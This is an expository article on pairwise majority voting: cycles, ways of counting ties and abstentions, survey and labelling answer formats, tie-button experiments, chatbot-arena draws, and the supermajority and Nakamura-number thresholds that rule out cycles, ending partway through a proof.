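# Ties and abstentions in pairwise comparisons, and the majority needed to avoid cycles

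## Majority cycles and three ways to count a tie

In pairwise comparison, people see two options at a time and say which is better. Committees use it to choose between proposals, researchers use it in surveys, and companies use it to label data for training or testing AI systems. The simplest way to combine the answers is by majority, where the option that more respondents prefer in each pair beats the other. Two options can at worst tie, but three or more can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if every respondent has a consistent ranking.

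The Marquis de Condorcet argued for pairwise majorities in his *Essai* of 1785. A ballot on which each voter names one favourite doesn't show how the voter ranks the other candidates, so the candidate with the most votes may be one whom most voters like less than some rival. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates an example in which 60 voters choose among three candidates. C finishes last on the ordinary ballot, with 18 first choices to A's 23 and B's 19, but wins both direct comparisons, beating A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19.

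A few pages later, Condorcet kept the same first choices and changed only how the voters ranked the other two candidates. As Barnett shows, A then beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

### Three respondents and a cycle

Three people are enough to produce the same effect. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi use this smaller version, now the classical one, in *Consistent collective decisions under majorities based on difference of votes*.

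| Respondent | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Each respondent's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of respondents makes up each majority. Respondents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, respondents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and respondents 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

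These answers don't settle on a winner, because two of the three respondents prefer C to A, two prefer B to C, and two prefer A to B. Running the comparisons one after another and dropping each loser does produce a winner, but whoever sets the order can choose it, since the option left out of the first comparison always wins. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

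Ranking the options is no easier. Each of the six possible rankings of three options contradicts at least one of the three majorities, so the analyst has to decide which majority to overrule. With many options, that decision also becomes hard to compute. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that disagrees least with the respondents' rankings. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case as the number of options grows. Zwicker (2016), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces this difficulty, for a family of related rules, to the cyclic component of the pairwise results. When that component is zero, a computer can find the answer in reasonable time.

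Condorcet took cycles as a sign that the voters were uncertain, not as a fatal flaw in the method. He proposed dropping the weakest majorities until a usable result remained.

### Orders, transitivity and acyclicity

A linear order is a ranking without ties, such as A first, B second, C third. A weak order may contain ties, such as A first with B and C tied for second, but if A ties B and B ties C, then A must tie C. Wins are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, as in any linear order. They are acyclic if no chain of wins leads back to its starting point. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties C, the wins are acyclic because nothing beats A, but they are not transitive because A does not beat C.

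With three options, there are three pairs to compare. In each pair, either option can win or the two can tie, which makes 27 possible group results. Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi sort these results by how consistent they are.

| Group result | Example | Number of the 27 | Transitive wins? | Acyclic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear order | A beats B and C, B beats C | 6 | yes | yes |
| Weak order with one tie | A beats B and C, B ties C | 6 | yes | yes |
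| Three-way tie | all pairs tie | 1 | yes | yes |
| One win, two ties | A beats B, C ties both | 6 | yes | yes |
| Two wins, one tie | A beats B, B beats C, A ties C | 6 | no | yes |
| Cycle | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 2 | no | no |

In the row with one win and two ties, the wins form no cycle, but the ties are not transitive, because C ties with both A and B while A beats B. A single person's answers can show the same pattern, for instance when differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

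For most practical purposes, acyclicity is the property to aim for, although Zwicker notes that it is strictly weaker than transitivity. If there are no cycles, we can start from any option and keep moving to one that beats it without ever revisiting an option, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. Ranking that option first, removing it, and repeating the process with the rest produces a ranking that contradicts no majority. Such a ranking can exist even when transitivity fails, but not when there is a cycle.

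Whether a cycle appears also depends on how large a lead counts as a win. In *Preference intensities and majority decisions based on difference of support between alternatives*, García-Lapresta and Llamazares give an example with 20 people, of whom 5 rank the options A, B, C, 6 rank them B, C, A, and 9 rank them C, A, B. C leads A by 15 to 5, A leads B by 14 to 6, and B leads C by 11 to 9. If any lead counts as a win, the result is a cycle. If a win requires a lead of more than 2, B and C tie, which breaks the cycle, while C still beats A and A still beats B. With a required lead of more than 8, only C's win over A remains, and with more than 10 all three options tie. Raising the required lead removes the cycle by turning wins into ties, so a designer who raises it has to accept more pairs on which the group reaches no decision.

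### The third answer and the denominator

So far, every respondent has preferred one option in each pair. Real questionnaires often also offer "equal" or "cannot say", and people skip questions even when the form doesn't invite them to. A tie is an answer that two options are equally good or that the respondent sees no difference between them. An abstention is a comparison that the respondent could have answered but didn't.

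If every respondent prefers either x or y, "more than half of the respondents prefer x" and "more respondents prefer x than prefer y" are the same condition. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, point out that the two conditions can differ once there is a third option, such as abstaining, and that parliaments have dealt with this problem in different ways. The Swedish Riksdag compares only the yes and no votes. The Finnish parliament requires yes votes from more than half of the members present, so an abstention has the effect of a no. For organic laws, the Spanish Congress requires yes votes from more than half of all its members, so an absence also has that effect. Norway's Storting avoids the problem with a norm that every member attends and votes for or against.

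The term "two-thirds majority" can refer to different rules. *Majorities* (2023), a page by Germany's federal returning officer (the Bundeswahlleiterin), lists two kinds, one requiring two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and the other requiring two thirds of everyone entitled to vote. Theorists have sometimes neglected such differences too. In *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, Dougherty and Edward (2010) introduced their comparison by complaining that the difference between simple and absolute majority rule had received little attention.

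For a single pair, let a be the number of respondents who prefer x, b the number who prefer y, and t the number who tie or abstain, so that the total is n = a + b + t. Three counts are in common use:

- share of all: a / n
- share of expressed: a / (a + b)
- margin: a − b

Each count gives a family of rules, and Llamazares (2005) defines all three families in *The forgotten decision rules*. Under the first, x beats y if a exceeds a fixed fraction of n. Under the second, x beats y if a exceeds a fixed multiple of b, which is equivalent to a threshold on the share of expressed preferences. For example, "more than twice as many for x as for y" means "more than two thirds of those who took a side". Under the third, x beats y if a − b exceeds a fixed number k.

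Now let 100 respondents compare x with y. Forty prefer x, 25 prefer y, and 35 have no preference.

| Count | Calculation | Result for x |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Share of expressed | 40 / 65 | 61.5% |
| Margin | 40 − 25 | 15 |
| Half-vote score | (40 + 17.5) / 100 | 57.5% |

An analyst who requires more than half of all respondents reports that x does not beat y, while one who requires more than half of those with a preference reports a fairly comfortable win for x. x's share of all respondents is its share of those with a preference times the expressed rate, p, the fraction of respondents who state a preference. Here p is 0.65, so x's share of all respondents is 0.65 × 61.5% = 40%. To win more than half of all respondents at this expressed rate, x would need 51 of the 65 people who took a side. If p is one half or less, neither option can win more than half of all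 respondents, even if everyone with a preference agrees.

### Half a vote for each side

The last row of the table shows a popular way of keeping ties in the data: score a preference for x as 1, a preference for y as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then take the average. It looks like a fourth rule, but it is the margin rule in another form. As García-Lapresta and Llamazares show, x collects a + t/2 points and y collects b + t/2. The halves cancel when one subtracts, leaving a − b. Written as an average over all n respondents, the score for x is

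0.5 + (a − b) / 2n

and a margin above k is therefore the same thing as an average above 0.5 + k/2n. In the example, 0.5 + 15/200 gives the 57.5% in the table.

A half-vote score therefore does not give the share of any group of people who prefer x. A score of 57.5% can result from 40 against 25 with 35 ties, or from 15 against 0 with 85 ties, where the share of all is 15% and the share of expressed is 100%. A reader who sees only "x wins 57.5% of comparisons" cannot tell a modest lead in a divided group from a unanimous opinion held by a few people.

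The equivalence holds only when the middle answer is worth one half and every preference is worth a full point. García-Lapresta and Llamazares also allow respondents to state how strongly they prefer an option, as a number between 0 and 1, and the average can then favor the option that fewer people prefer. In one of their examples, five people give x the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Three of the five prefer x, but the average is 0.44, so y wins.

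How the three counts behave in extreme cases is a reasonable guide to choosing among them. Llamazares imagines 101 voters and three results.

| For x, for y | Share of all | Share of expressed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 51, 50 | 50.5% | 50.5% | 1 |
| 50, 0 | 49.5% | 100% | 50 |

A rule based only on the share of expressed preferences lets one person decide for a hundred others who have no preference. So does a rule that accepts any positive margin, and Zwicker remarks that "majority" is then something of a misnomer. Requiring support from more than half of all respondents prevents this but produces a result that Llamazares calls paradoxical. Among 101 respondents, x wins when 51 favour it and 50 oppose it, but fails to win when 50 favour it and nobody opposes it.

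His preferred remedy is to require a sizeable margin. If x must lead by more than 25 votes, it needs 26 supporters when nobody opposes it, 27 when one person does, and so on. The results 1–0 and 51–50 then both count as ties, while 50–0 is a win. The rule is also stable, because at least 26 people must change sides to turn a win for x into a win for y.

The argument against margin rules is that they satisfy cancellation, meaning that the result stays the same if two people who find the options equal replace one supporter of x and one supporter of y. Llamazares proves that margin rules are the only rules that satisfy both cancellation and some undemanding conditions (equal treatment of respondents and of options, no penalty for gaining support, respect for unanimity). A designer who uses a margin or half votes therefore treats two people who disagree as equivalent to two people who are indifferent.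 That may be acceptable for picking the better of two designs for a form, but it is harder to accept for learning whether a question is controversial, because a 50–50 split and a hundred ties both produce a margin of zero.

### When nobody ties

If every respondent takes a side, all of these differences vanish. Then t = 0 and a + b = n, so the share of all equals the share of expressed, and the half-vote score equals both. The margin becomes a − (n − a) = 2a − n, and Diss and Pérez-Asurmendi use this to turn one kind of threshold into the other:

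a − b > k holds exactly when a / n > 0.5 + k/2n

If 60 respondents prefer x and 40 prefer y, a 60% share and a margin of 20 describe the same result. Without ties or abstentions, the two measures also rank majorities by strength in the same order, which matters when a cycle is repaired by discarding its weakest link. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) lists several measures of strength, including the margin, the ratio a/b and the number of supporters, and observes that they are all equivalent when every voter submits a linear order.

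With ties, the three ways of counting can give different results, including on whether a cycle exists. If three people who find all the options equal join the three respondents with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three people with a preference still support each link of the cycle. The share of expressed preferences is still 66.7% and the margin is still 1, so the cycle remains if the rule is "more for than against". But two out of six is only a third of all respondents, so if the rule is "more than half of all", no option beats any other and there is no cycle.

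Condorcet already knew that a strict enough requirement prevents cycles, and in Barnett's translation he asks for "a plurality of one third". In the pair with 40 for x, 25 for y and 35 without a preference, x meets that requirement if "plurality" means a share of all respondents (40%), but not if it means a margin (15 out of 100).

The 35 people's answers are just as ambiguous. Suppose that 10 of them compared x and y carefully and found them equal, while 25 skipped the question. If skipping tells us nothing about how those 25 compare x and y, it makes sense to leave them out, and x has the support of 40 out of 75, or 53.3%. If they skipped because they refused to choose, they belong in the total, and x is back at 40%. Anyone who designs such a survey or judges its results has to decide what the third answer means and which threshold goes with which count.

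## Choosing the answer format

The designer settles much of that decision when writing the form, because respondents can give only the answers it offers. Six formats cover most surveys and labelling tasks.

| Format | Possible answers | Third answer it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | none, unless people skip |
| Choice with "equal" | A, B or equal | ties that may not carry over |
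| Choice with "cannot say" or skip | A, B or no preference stated | missing answers |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | A, B or one of the two | two kinds of tie, which may not carry over |
| Graded preference | much better, slightly better and so on | ties at the midpoint, if there is one, which may not carry over |
| Sorting or rating | a level for each option | ties that always carry over |

With forced choice, the data contain exactly one preference per pair if every pair comes up once and nobody skips one, as *Extracting preference relations from data* explains. The answers can still be inconsistent. Three options allow eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so a respondent who guesses every time has a one in four chance of producing a cycle.

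If the form also offers "equal" as an answer, respondents can give any of the same 27 patterns as in the group results above, including the 14 that are not weak orders.

"Cannot say" means that the respondent cannot compare the options, which is different from finding them equal. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. A small discount on one of them is a rough way to distinguish the two cases, because a buyer who finds them equal should then choose the discounted one, while a buyer who cannot compare them may still be unable to decide.

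An analyst should therefore treat "cannot say" as a missing answer. Someone who knows A and C but has never heard of B may prefer A to C and skip the other two pairs. Coding those skips as ties would rank B level with both A and C, which the respondent never claimed. In *Free Triples, Large Indifference Classes and the Majority Rule*, Barberà and Ehlers (2007) do not separate ties from unstated preferences, arguing that both have the same effect under majority rule. This is true as long as the rule only compares supporters with opponents, but not if the analyst includes ties in the total and leaves out missing answers.

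Whether people answer can also depend on their preferences. *Condorcet efficiency of general weighted scoring rules under IAC* (Diss, Kamwa and colleagues, 2021) gives each absent voter a complete ranking, and in two of its scenarios that ranking determines who abstains. In one, only supporters of the strongest candidate abstain, because they feel sure of winning, and in the other, only that candidate's opponents abstain, because they see no hope. People may skip survey questions for similar reasons, and the remaining answers would then misrepresent the group.

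Some forms split the tie into "both good" and "both bad", which separates two excellent answers from two useless ones. The analyst can merge these categories later but can't recover them from a plain tie. The split also allows a check on the respondent, since calling an option "good" beside one rival and "bad" beside another suggests a shifting standard or a mistake. Ties are not necessarily transitive, however, because a respondent may call A and B both good, call B and C both good, and still prefer A to C.

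A graded scale, with answers such as "much better", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "much worse", forces a choice unless it has a midpoint for "equal". *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* describes a version for three items at once, in which respondents click anywhere inside a triangle with an item at each corner. A click on the line from A's corner through the centre ties B and C. Because one click places all three items, the result is always a weak order. But few respondents will click exactly on the line, so the analyst has to decide how close counts as a tie. With such a tolerance, A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C.

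### Small differences that add up

Duncan Luce described the classic source of such ties in a 1956 paper on what he called semiorders. Duffy and Smith (2024) retell his example in *The random thickness of indifference*. In a long row of cups of coffee, the first cup has no sugar, the second has one gram, the third has two, and so on. A drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last.

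Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. Suppose a respondent likes her coffee sweet and notices a difference in sugar only if it is at least 3 grams. She compares four cups with 0, 2, 4 and 6 grams of sugar.

| Cups | Difference | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g or 2 g | 2 g | equal |
| 2 g or 4 g | 2 g | equal |
| 4 g or 6 g | 2 g | equal |
| 0 g or 4 g | 4 g | prefers 4 g |
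| 2 g or 6 g | 4 g | prefers 6 g |
| 0 g or 6 g | 6 g | prefers 6 g |

Each answer is sensible, but if ties were transitive, all four cups would have to be equal. In general, a semiorder gives every option x a value u(x) and sets a fixed threshold d. The respondent prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y) is at least d, and answers "equal" when the two values differ by less than d. Her preferences remain transitive. If x is at least 3 grams sweeter than y, and y at least 3 grams sweeter than z, then x is at least 6 grams sweeter than z, and she notices the difference. Such a respondent never produces a cycle on her own.

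The same pattern can arise without a threshold when a person's opinion shifts between questions. Suppose she first ranks A and B equal, both above C, and later ranks A above B and C, with those two equal. Both opinions are weak orders. If she compares A with B while holding the first opinion and B with C while holding the second, she answers "equal" both times, but she prefers A to C under either opinion.

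Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, tested whether shifting weak orders could explain real choices. They let people state no preference between two gambles, in a kind of task long associated with intransitive choices. The answers varied, but they fitted a model in which a person always holds some weak order, which changes over time. So a single set of answers with ties that do not carry over is poor evidence of a fixed threshold. To tell the two explanations apart, a designer has to ask the same people about the same pairs more than once.

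### Why sorting gives weak orders

Sorting keeps a respondent's ties consistent. The respondent assigns each option to a level, and the analyst derives the pairwise results from the levels. The option on the higher level wins, and options on the same level tie. If A ties with B and B ties with C, all three are on the same level, so A also ties with C. The same is true of star ratings, school grades and any other format that gives each option one value.

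If the coffee drinker sorts her four cups into "too bitter" and "sweet enough", she might put 0 and 2 grams in the first group and 4 and 6 in the second. Her ties are now transitive, but the sorted data show a preference for 4 grams over 2, a difference that she cannot taste. Any line between the groups would separate two neighbouring cups in this way. Consistency that comes from the format is therefore not evidence about the respondent. Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) object to rating scales on similar grounds in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*. They argue that a scale assumes an order that researchers should first test, and that pairwise questions make the test possible.

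Sorting options into a few levels also forces some of them to tie. Ten options make 45 pairs. At least 5 of those pairs tie with five levels, at least 12 with three levels, and at least 20 with two. The number of levels also affects the majority needed to rule out a cycle, as the next section explains.

Ratings require far fewer answers, since ten options need ten ratings instead of 45 comparisons. Respondents don't have to use the scale in the same way. If a strict rater gives A three stars and B one, and a generous rater gives A five and B four, both count as preferring A. This works only when the same person rates both options. If one person rates A and another rates B, the gap may reflect only the difference between the raters.

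### What people do with a tie button

Duffy and Smith tested how the same people choose with and without a tie button. They showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more for choosing the longer one. The longer line always measured 240 pixels and the shorter one between 210 and 239, and the participants knew that the lines in a pair were never equal. Each participant judged 12 pairs ten times, five times with two buttons and five with a third button that let the computer flip a coin.

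| Difference | Forced: longer | Forced: shorter | With button: longer | With button: indifferent | With button: shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 281 | 284 | 259 | 105 | 201 |
| 5 pixels | 391 | 174 | 340 | 84 | 141 |
| 11 pixels | 481 | 84 | 440 | 61 | 64 |
| 20 pixels | 545 | 20 | 522 | 34 | 9 |
| 30 pixels | 557 | 8 | 547 | 12 | 6 |
| All 12 pairs | 5,167 | 1,613 | 4,708 | 842 | 1,230 |

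People used the third button in 12% of the trials that offered it, and in 19% of those where the lines differed by a single pixel. Without the button, there were 459 more correct choices and 383 more wrong ones, which suggests that would-be ties split about 55 to 45, only slightly better than chance. Counting each tie as half a vote gives the longer line 75.6%, close to the 76.2% it won under forced choice. Leaving out the ties gives it 79.3%.

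Participants rarely chose "indifferent" consistently for the same pair. In 518 cases, a participant chose it at least once in the five showings of a pair, but in only 3 of those cases did they choose it all five times. Even when the lines differed by one pixel and forced choices split almost evenly, more people picked the longer line than the shorter one when they could also answer "indifferent". Luce's fixed threshold is therefore a simplification. People seem to have a range in which they sometimes answer "indifferent", so a single tie is weak evidence of what the same person would answer next time.

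People also differ in how often they call a tie. Of the 113 participants, 21 never did, and risk-averse people did so more often, perhaps because pressing the button meant a coin flip. Participants don't seem to have used ties to save time, since indifferent answers took longer than wrong choices. Annotators paid per item might behave differently, which a labelling project can check by recording the time for each answer.

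Tyumeneva and Vergeles tested how a tie option affects consistency. They gave 250 students 27 pairs of reasons for studying and had them choose which reason in each pair mattered more. A separate group of 94 got the same pairs with an added "equally important" option, to be used only if they really could not decide. About 47% of the second group used it at least once, and those who did used it for six pairs on average, so ties made up roughly one in ten of the group's answers. The share of triads (sets of three reasons) that broke transitivity was 5% without the tie option and 4% with it.

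The two groups broke transitivity at almost the same rate, but a tie button creates more ways to be inconsistent. A student who guessed every answer would break transitivity in 25% of triads with two buttons, and in about a third of them if she also had an "equal" button and pressed it as often as the second group did. Relative to guessing, the group with the tie button was therefore somewhat more consistent. The comparison can't support much more than that, because the groups were separate samples and weren't randomly assigned.

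The same arithmetic weakens another of their results. Among students with at least one violation, those who tied more also had more violations, with a correlation of 0.74. Tyumeneva and Vergeles suspect that both arise when reasons feel almost equally important. But part of the correlation is automatic, because a triad with two ties and one preference always breaks transitivity. The coffee drinker would also count as a violator, although she never contradicts herself about which cup is better. Anyone who uses transitivity to screen out careless respondents should therefore count cycles separately from intransitive ties.

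The evidence for a skip option is stronger. Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed people 26 menus, each with two to five similarly priced headsets that had different features. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset. Postponing cost winners 50 pence or £1, and changing an earlier choice cost them £4 or £6, depending on the experiment.

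Participants counted as consistent if they never picked headset x from one menu and headset y from another when both menus contained x and y. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"*, which counts every participant, reports that 73 of 130 people (56%) were consistent when they had to choose, compared with 155 of 215 (72%) when they could postpone choosing. The difference was statistically significant in the two experiments combined (p = 0.003), but not in the second experiment alone (p = 0.121).

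Some of the difference may again be automatic, since people who postpone choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. But difficult choices also seem to have played a part. People who scored high on an indecisiveness questionnaire contradicted themselves more often when they had to choose, and they were the ones who postponed when they could. The gap between the groups also narrowed as the experiment went on, which suggests that some people worked out their preferences while answering.

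A survey that offers only "equal" or only "not now" can't show whether a respondent is indifferent or undecided. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, tried to detect both states with the same kind of task. His 282 participants could choose several bundles of gift cards from one menu, and some of them could also decline to choose. Picking two bundles together is a sign of indifference, while declining is a sign of indecision. A survey can do something similar by offering both buttons.

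### Ties in votes between chatbots

The largest public collections of pairwise judgments now come from websites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one or for a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three sets of such votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on web search and 30,000 on images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws, about three times the rate in the experiments with lines and study motives. If 30% of votes are draws, a chatbot must win more than 71% of the decided votes to be preferred in over half of all votes, and if 40% are draws, it must win more than 83%.

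*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's developers counted these draws as halfway between a win and a loss. Under this scoring, a draw pulls the two chatbots' ratings together, as in chess, which makes sense if a draw is evidence that they are equally good. The paper instead proposes rating models with a separate category for ties.

Tang and colleagues doubted that it is. They replayed the votes in order, used the current ratings to predict each result, and compared updating the ratings after every vote with skipping the update after draws. Ignoring draws improved the predictions, including the predictions of draws. The average relative gains were modest, between 0.5% and 3% across four rating systems. For example, Elo's accuracy on the search votes rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help, so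 the draws themselves must have been the problem.

To see when draws occur, they then had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade the questions behind 3,000 of the text votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings hardly mattered, though draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

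If two chatbots of very different ability both name the capital of France correctly, voters are right to call the answers a draw. The rating system is wrong to then treat that as a draw between the chatbots. A survey has the same problem whenever respondents judge samples of the things being ranked, such as single essays by two writers. The more easy items the survey includes, the closer together the contestants will be ranked if a tie counts as half a vote for each.

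"Both good" and "both bad" buttons would show whether a draw means that both chatbots answered well or that both answered badly. Storing the question with each vote would also let the analyst see whether the draws cluster on a few questions.

### The case for and against forced choice

Forced choice gives the simplest data because everyone who answers takes a side, so the three counts agree. Respondents can't lower the expressed rate by reporting many ties, and a slight preference that they would otherwise report as a tie still counts. That preference was tiny in the line experiment, but a 55 to 45 split over thousands of judgments is useful information.

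The drawback is that nobody can tell those slight preferences from firm ones. The choices between Duffy and Smith's one-pixel lines split 281 to 284, as they might on a question that firmly divides people. People who guess may also favour one side of the screen, which gives the option on that side extra votes. Showing each option on the left for half of the respondents, chosen at random, prevents this from favouring one option overall.

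The answer format may also affect how consistently people answer. The headset experiments suggest that people contradict themselves more when they must choose between things they can't compare. *Preferences for public involvement in health service decisions* similarly argues that answers should be more reliable when respondents can state indifference, since otherwise they may pick at random. But the evidence for offering "equal" is weaker than for offering "not now". Tyumeneva and Vergeles found about as many violations with a tie option as without, and the line experiment shows that ties are themselves unstable.

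Forced choice suits comparisons in which nearly everyone can form a view and a wrong answer in a close case does little harm. It suits value questions and unfamiliar options much less, because refusing to choose may be a respondent's most accurate answer.

A follow-up question avoids much of the trade-off, but it means asking two questions about every pair. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues made people choose between two headsets and then asked whether they preferred the one they had picked, had found both equally good and chosen at random, or had another reason. An analyst can treat such data as forced choices or as choices with ties and compare the results.

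### Which format to use

Sorting options into levels is the best starting point for ranking many options when each respondent can look at all of them. It takes the fewest answers and guarantees that each respondent's answers form a weak order. The designer should use enough levels to separate the options that matter, and add pairwise questions for those that end up close together.

When respondents can judge only two things at a time, such as long chatbot replies, the best answer format depends on how the result will be used. Forced choice is usually enough to pick the better of two versions. If the goal is to find out how many people actually prefer one version, the form should offer separate "equal" and "cannot say" buttons and explain both, for example as "I compared them and see no difference" and "I don't know enough to compare them". Where quality varies a lot from item to item, "both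 good" and "both bad" are better than a plain "equal". Graded answers are worth the effort only if the analyst will use the grades, since a simple majority count ignores them.

Whatever the format, the data file should have a separate code for each kind of answer, and should distinguish skipped questions from those the respondent never saw. A pilot with a few dozen people, half of them using a forced version, shows how many ties and missing answers to expect. Discovering a low expressed rate in the pilot is better than discovering it after collecting the full data, especially if the rule requires more than half of all respondents.

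## The majority that makes a cycle impossible

In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a respondent with consistent preferences supports at most two of the three results. If she prefers A to B and B to C, for example, she doesn't prefer C to A. So 100 such respondents cast at most 200 votes for the three results, and at least one result gets 66 votes or fewer. The cycle therefore can't occur if an option needs the support of more than two thirds of all respondents to beat another.

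The same counting argument applies to longer cycles. In a cycle of c results, each consistent respondent supports at most c − 1 of them, so the weakest result has the support of at most (c − 1)/c of all respondents. With m options, the longest possible cycle has m results, and shorter cycles have lower limits. Requiring every result to have the support of more than (m − 1)/m of all respondents therefore rules out every cycle.

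| Options | Share of all must exceed | Supporters needed among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 67 |
| 4 | 75% | 76 |
| 5 | 80% | 81 |
| 10 | 90% | 91 |
| 20 | 95% | 96 |

Respondents may tie or skip as many pairs as they like, because a tie or a missing answer doesn't support any step in a cycle. They may also tie A with B and B with C, yet prefer A to C. The proof only assumes that nobody's own preferences form a cycle, an assumption that careless or unreliable respondents may violate.

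### Why the bound cannot be lower

*Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) proved that the condition is also necessary. With T options and n people, some option always remains unbeaten if and only if the number of supporters required for one option to beat another exceeds ((T − 1)/T)n. Rotated rankings show why a lower requirement is not enough. Each of these four respondents moves the previous respondent's first choice to last place.

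| Respondent | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or D? | D or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | B | C | A |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B | B | C | D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | A | C | C | D |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | A | B | D | D |
| Majority | | A, 3 to 1 | B, 3 to 1 | C, 3 to 1 | D, 3 to 1 |

Every step has exactly 75% support. MacIver (2017) uses this construction in a blog post to point out that no single supermajority prevents cycles for every number of options. With 1,000 options and 1,000 rotated rankings, every step would have 99.9% support.

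Three rotated rankings of three options give each step of the cycle exactly two thirds support, so the cycle can occur under a rule that requires "at least two thirds" but not under one that requires "more than two thirds". With 99 respondents, the first rule requires 66 supporters and the second requires 67. With 100 respondents, both require 67 because two thirds of 100 isn't a whole number.

In the four-option example, A and C tie at 2 to 2, as do B and D, so no three of the options form a cycle, although all four do. When there are more than three options, requiring a majority of just over two thirds therefore prevents three-step cycles but not longer ones.

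When the options form a continuum, such as all the ways to divide a budget, Greenberg's threshold depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of options. Dividing a budget between two programmes leaves one quantity to choose, and requiring more than half the votes always leaves some division unbeaten. A third programme adds a second quantity and raises the threshold to two thirds. The result assumes that people who like two divisions also like the compromises between them. It guarantees an unbeaten division, but there may still be cycles among the others.

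### Respondents with unequal weight

Some projects give respondents different weights, for example by counting an expert's answer twice. In 1979, the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found a more general condition that covers such rules. A group of respondents is a winning coalition if its agreement is enough to make one option beat another. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) defines the Nakamura number as the smallest number of winning coalitions such that no respondent belongs to all of them.

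When five people decide by a majority of three, any two winning coalitions share at least one person, since two separate groups of three would need six people. But no one belongs to all three of the winning coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, so the Nakamura number is 3.

By Nakamura's theorem, which *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) restates and extends, a rule never produces a cycle if and only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. Majority rule among five people therefore rules out cycles only when there are no more than two options.

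To see why, suppose that three options form a cycle. A winning coalition supports each step. Anyone who belonged to all three coalitions would support the whole cycle, which a consistent person can't do, so the coalitions have no common member. Conversely, suppose that three winning coalitions have no common member. Then every respondent is missing from at least one of them, and can reject that coalition's step while supporting the other two. *Computability of simple games* (2007) builds a cycle in this way to prove the theorem.

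If any q of n respondents form a winning coalition, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. Freixas and Kurz credit this formula to Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, and to Peleg's work of 1978. For 100 respondents, it gives the same answer as the count of supporters. A requirement of 67 gives 100/33, which rounds up to 4, so three options cannot form a cycle. A requirement of 66 gives 100/34, which rounds up to 3, so cycles are ruled out only when there are two options.

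Freixas and Kurz prove that when voters have unequal weights, the formula still gives a lower bound on the Nakamura number if total weight replaces n and the required weight replaces q. Requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the total weight therefore remains safe for m options, though it may be stricter than necessary. In one of their examples, ten voters have a weight of 9, four have 2 and two have 1, and winning requires 90 of the total weight of 100. The formula gives 10, but the Nakamura number is 11, so the rule prevents cycles with up to ten options instead of nine. If one voter belongs to every winning coalition, cycles are impossible however many options there are.

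A rule that gives nobody a veto can't both prevent cycles among three or more options and pick a winner in every pair. Freixas and Kurz note that if nobody has a veto and the Nakamura number is above 3, some group of respondents is too small to win, and so is the group made up of everyone else.

### Sorting into a few levels

Thresholds of 90% or 95% are rarely practical. The threshold rises with the number of options because a respondent with a long ranking can support nearly every step of a cycle. If she ranks ten options from first to tenth, she supports nine steps and opposes only the one from the tenth back to the first. A respondent who sorts the same ten options into "good", "fair" and "poor" can support at most two steps before she has to oppose one, because two steps down take her from "good" to "poor".

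*Aggregation of coarse preferences* (Crès, 2001) shows that if every respondent sorts the options into at most L levels, requiring a share of expressed preferences above 1 − 1/L rules out cycles of any length. No lower threshold does so in every case.

The first half of the theorem has a short proof. Number the levels from 1 at the bottom to L at the top, and follow one respondent around the cycle, moving from the winner to the loser at each step. When she supports a step, her level falls by at least one. When she opposes a step, it rises by at most L − 1. When she ties the two options, it stays the same. At the end of the cycle her level is back where it started, so the rises and falls cancel. She therefore supports at most L − 1 times as many steps as she opposes.

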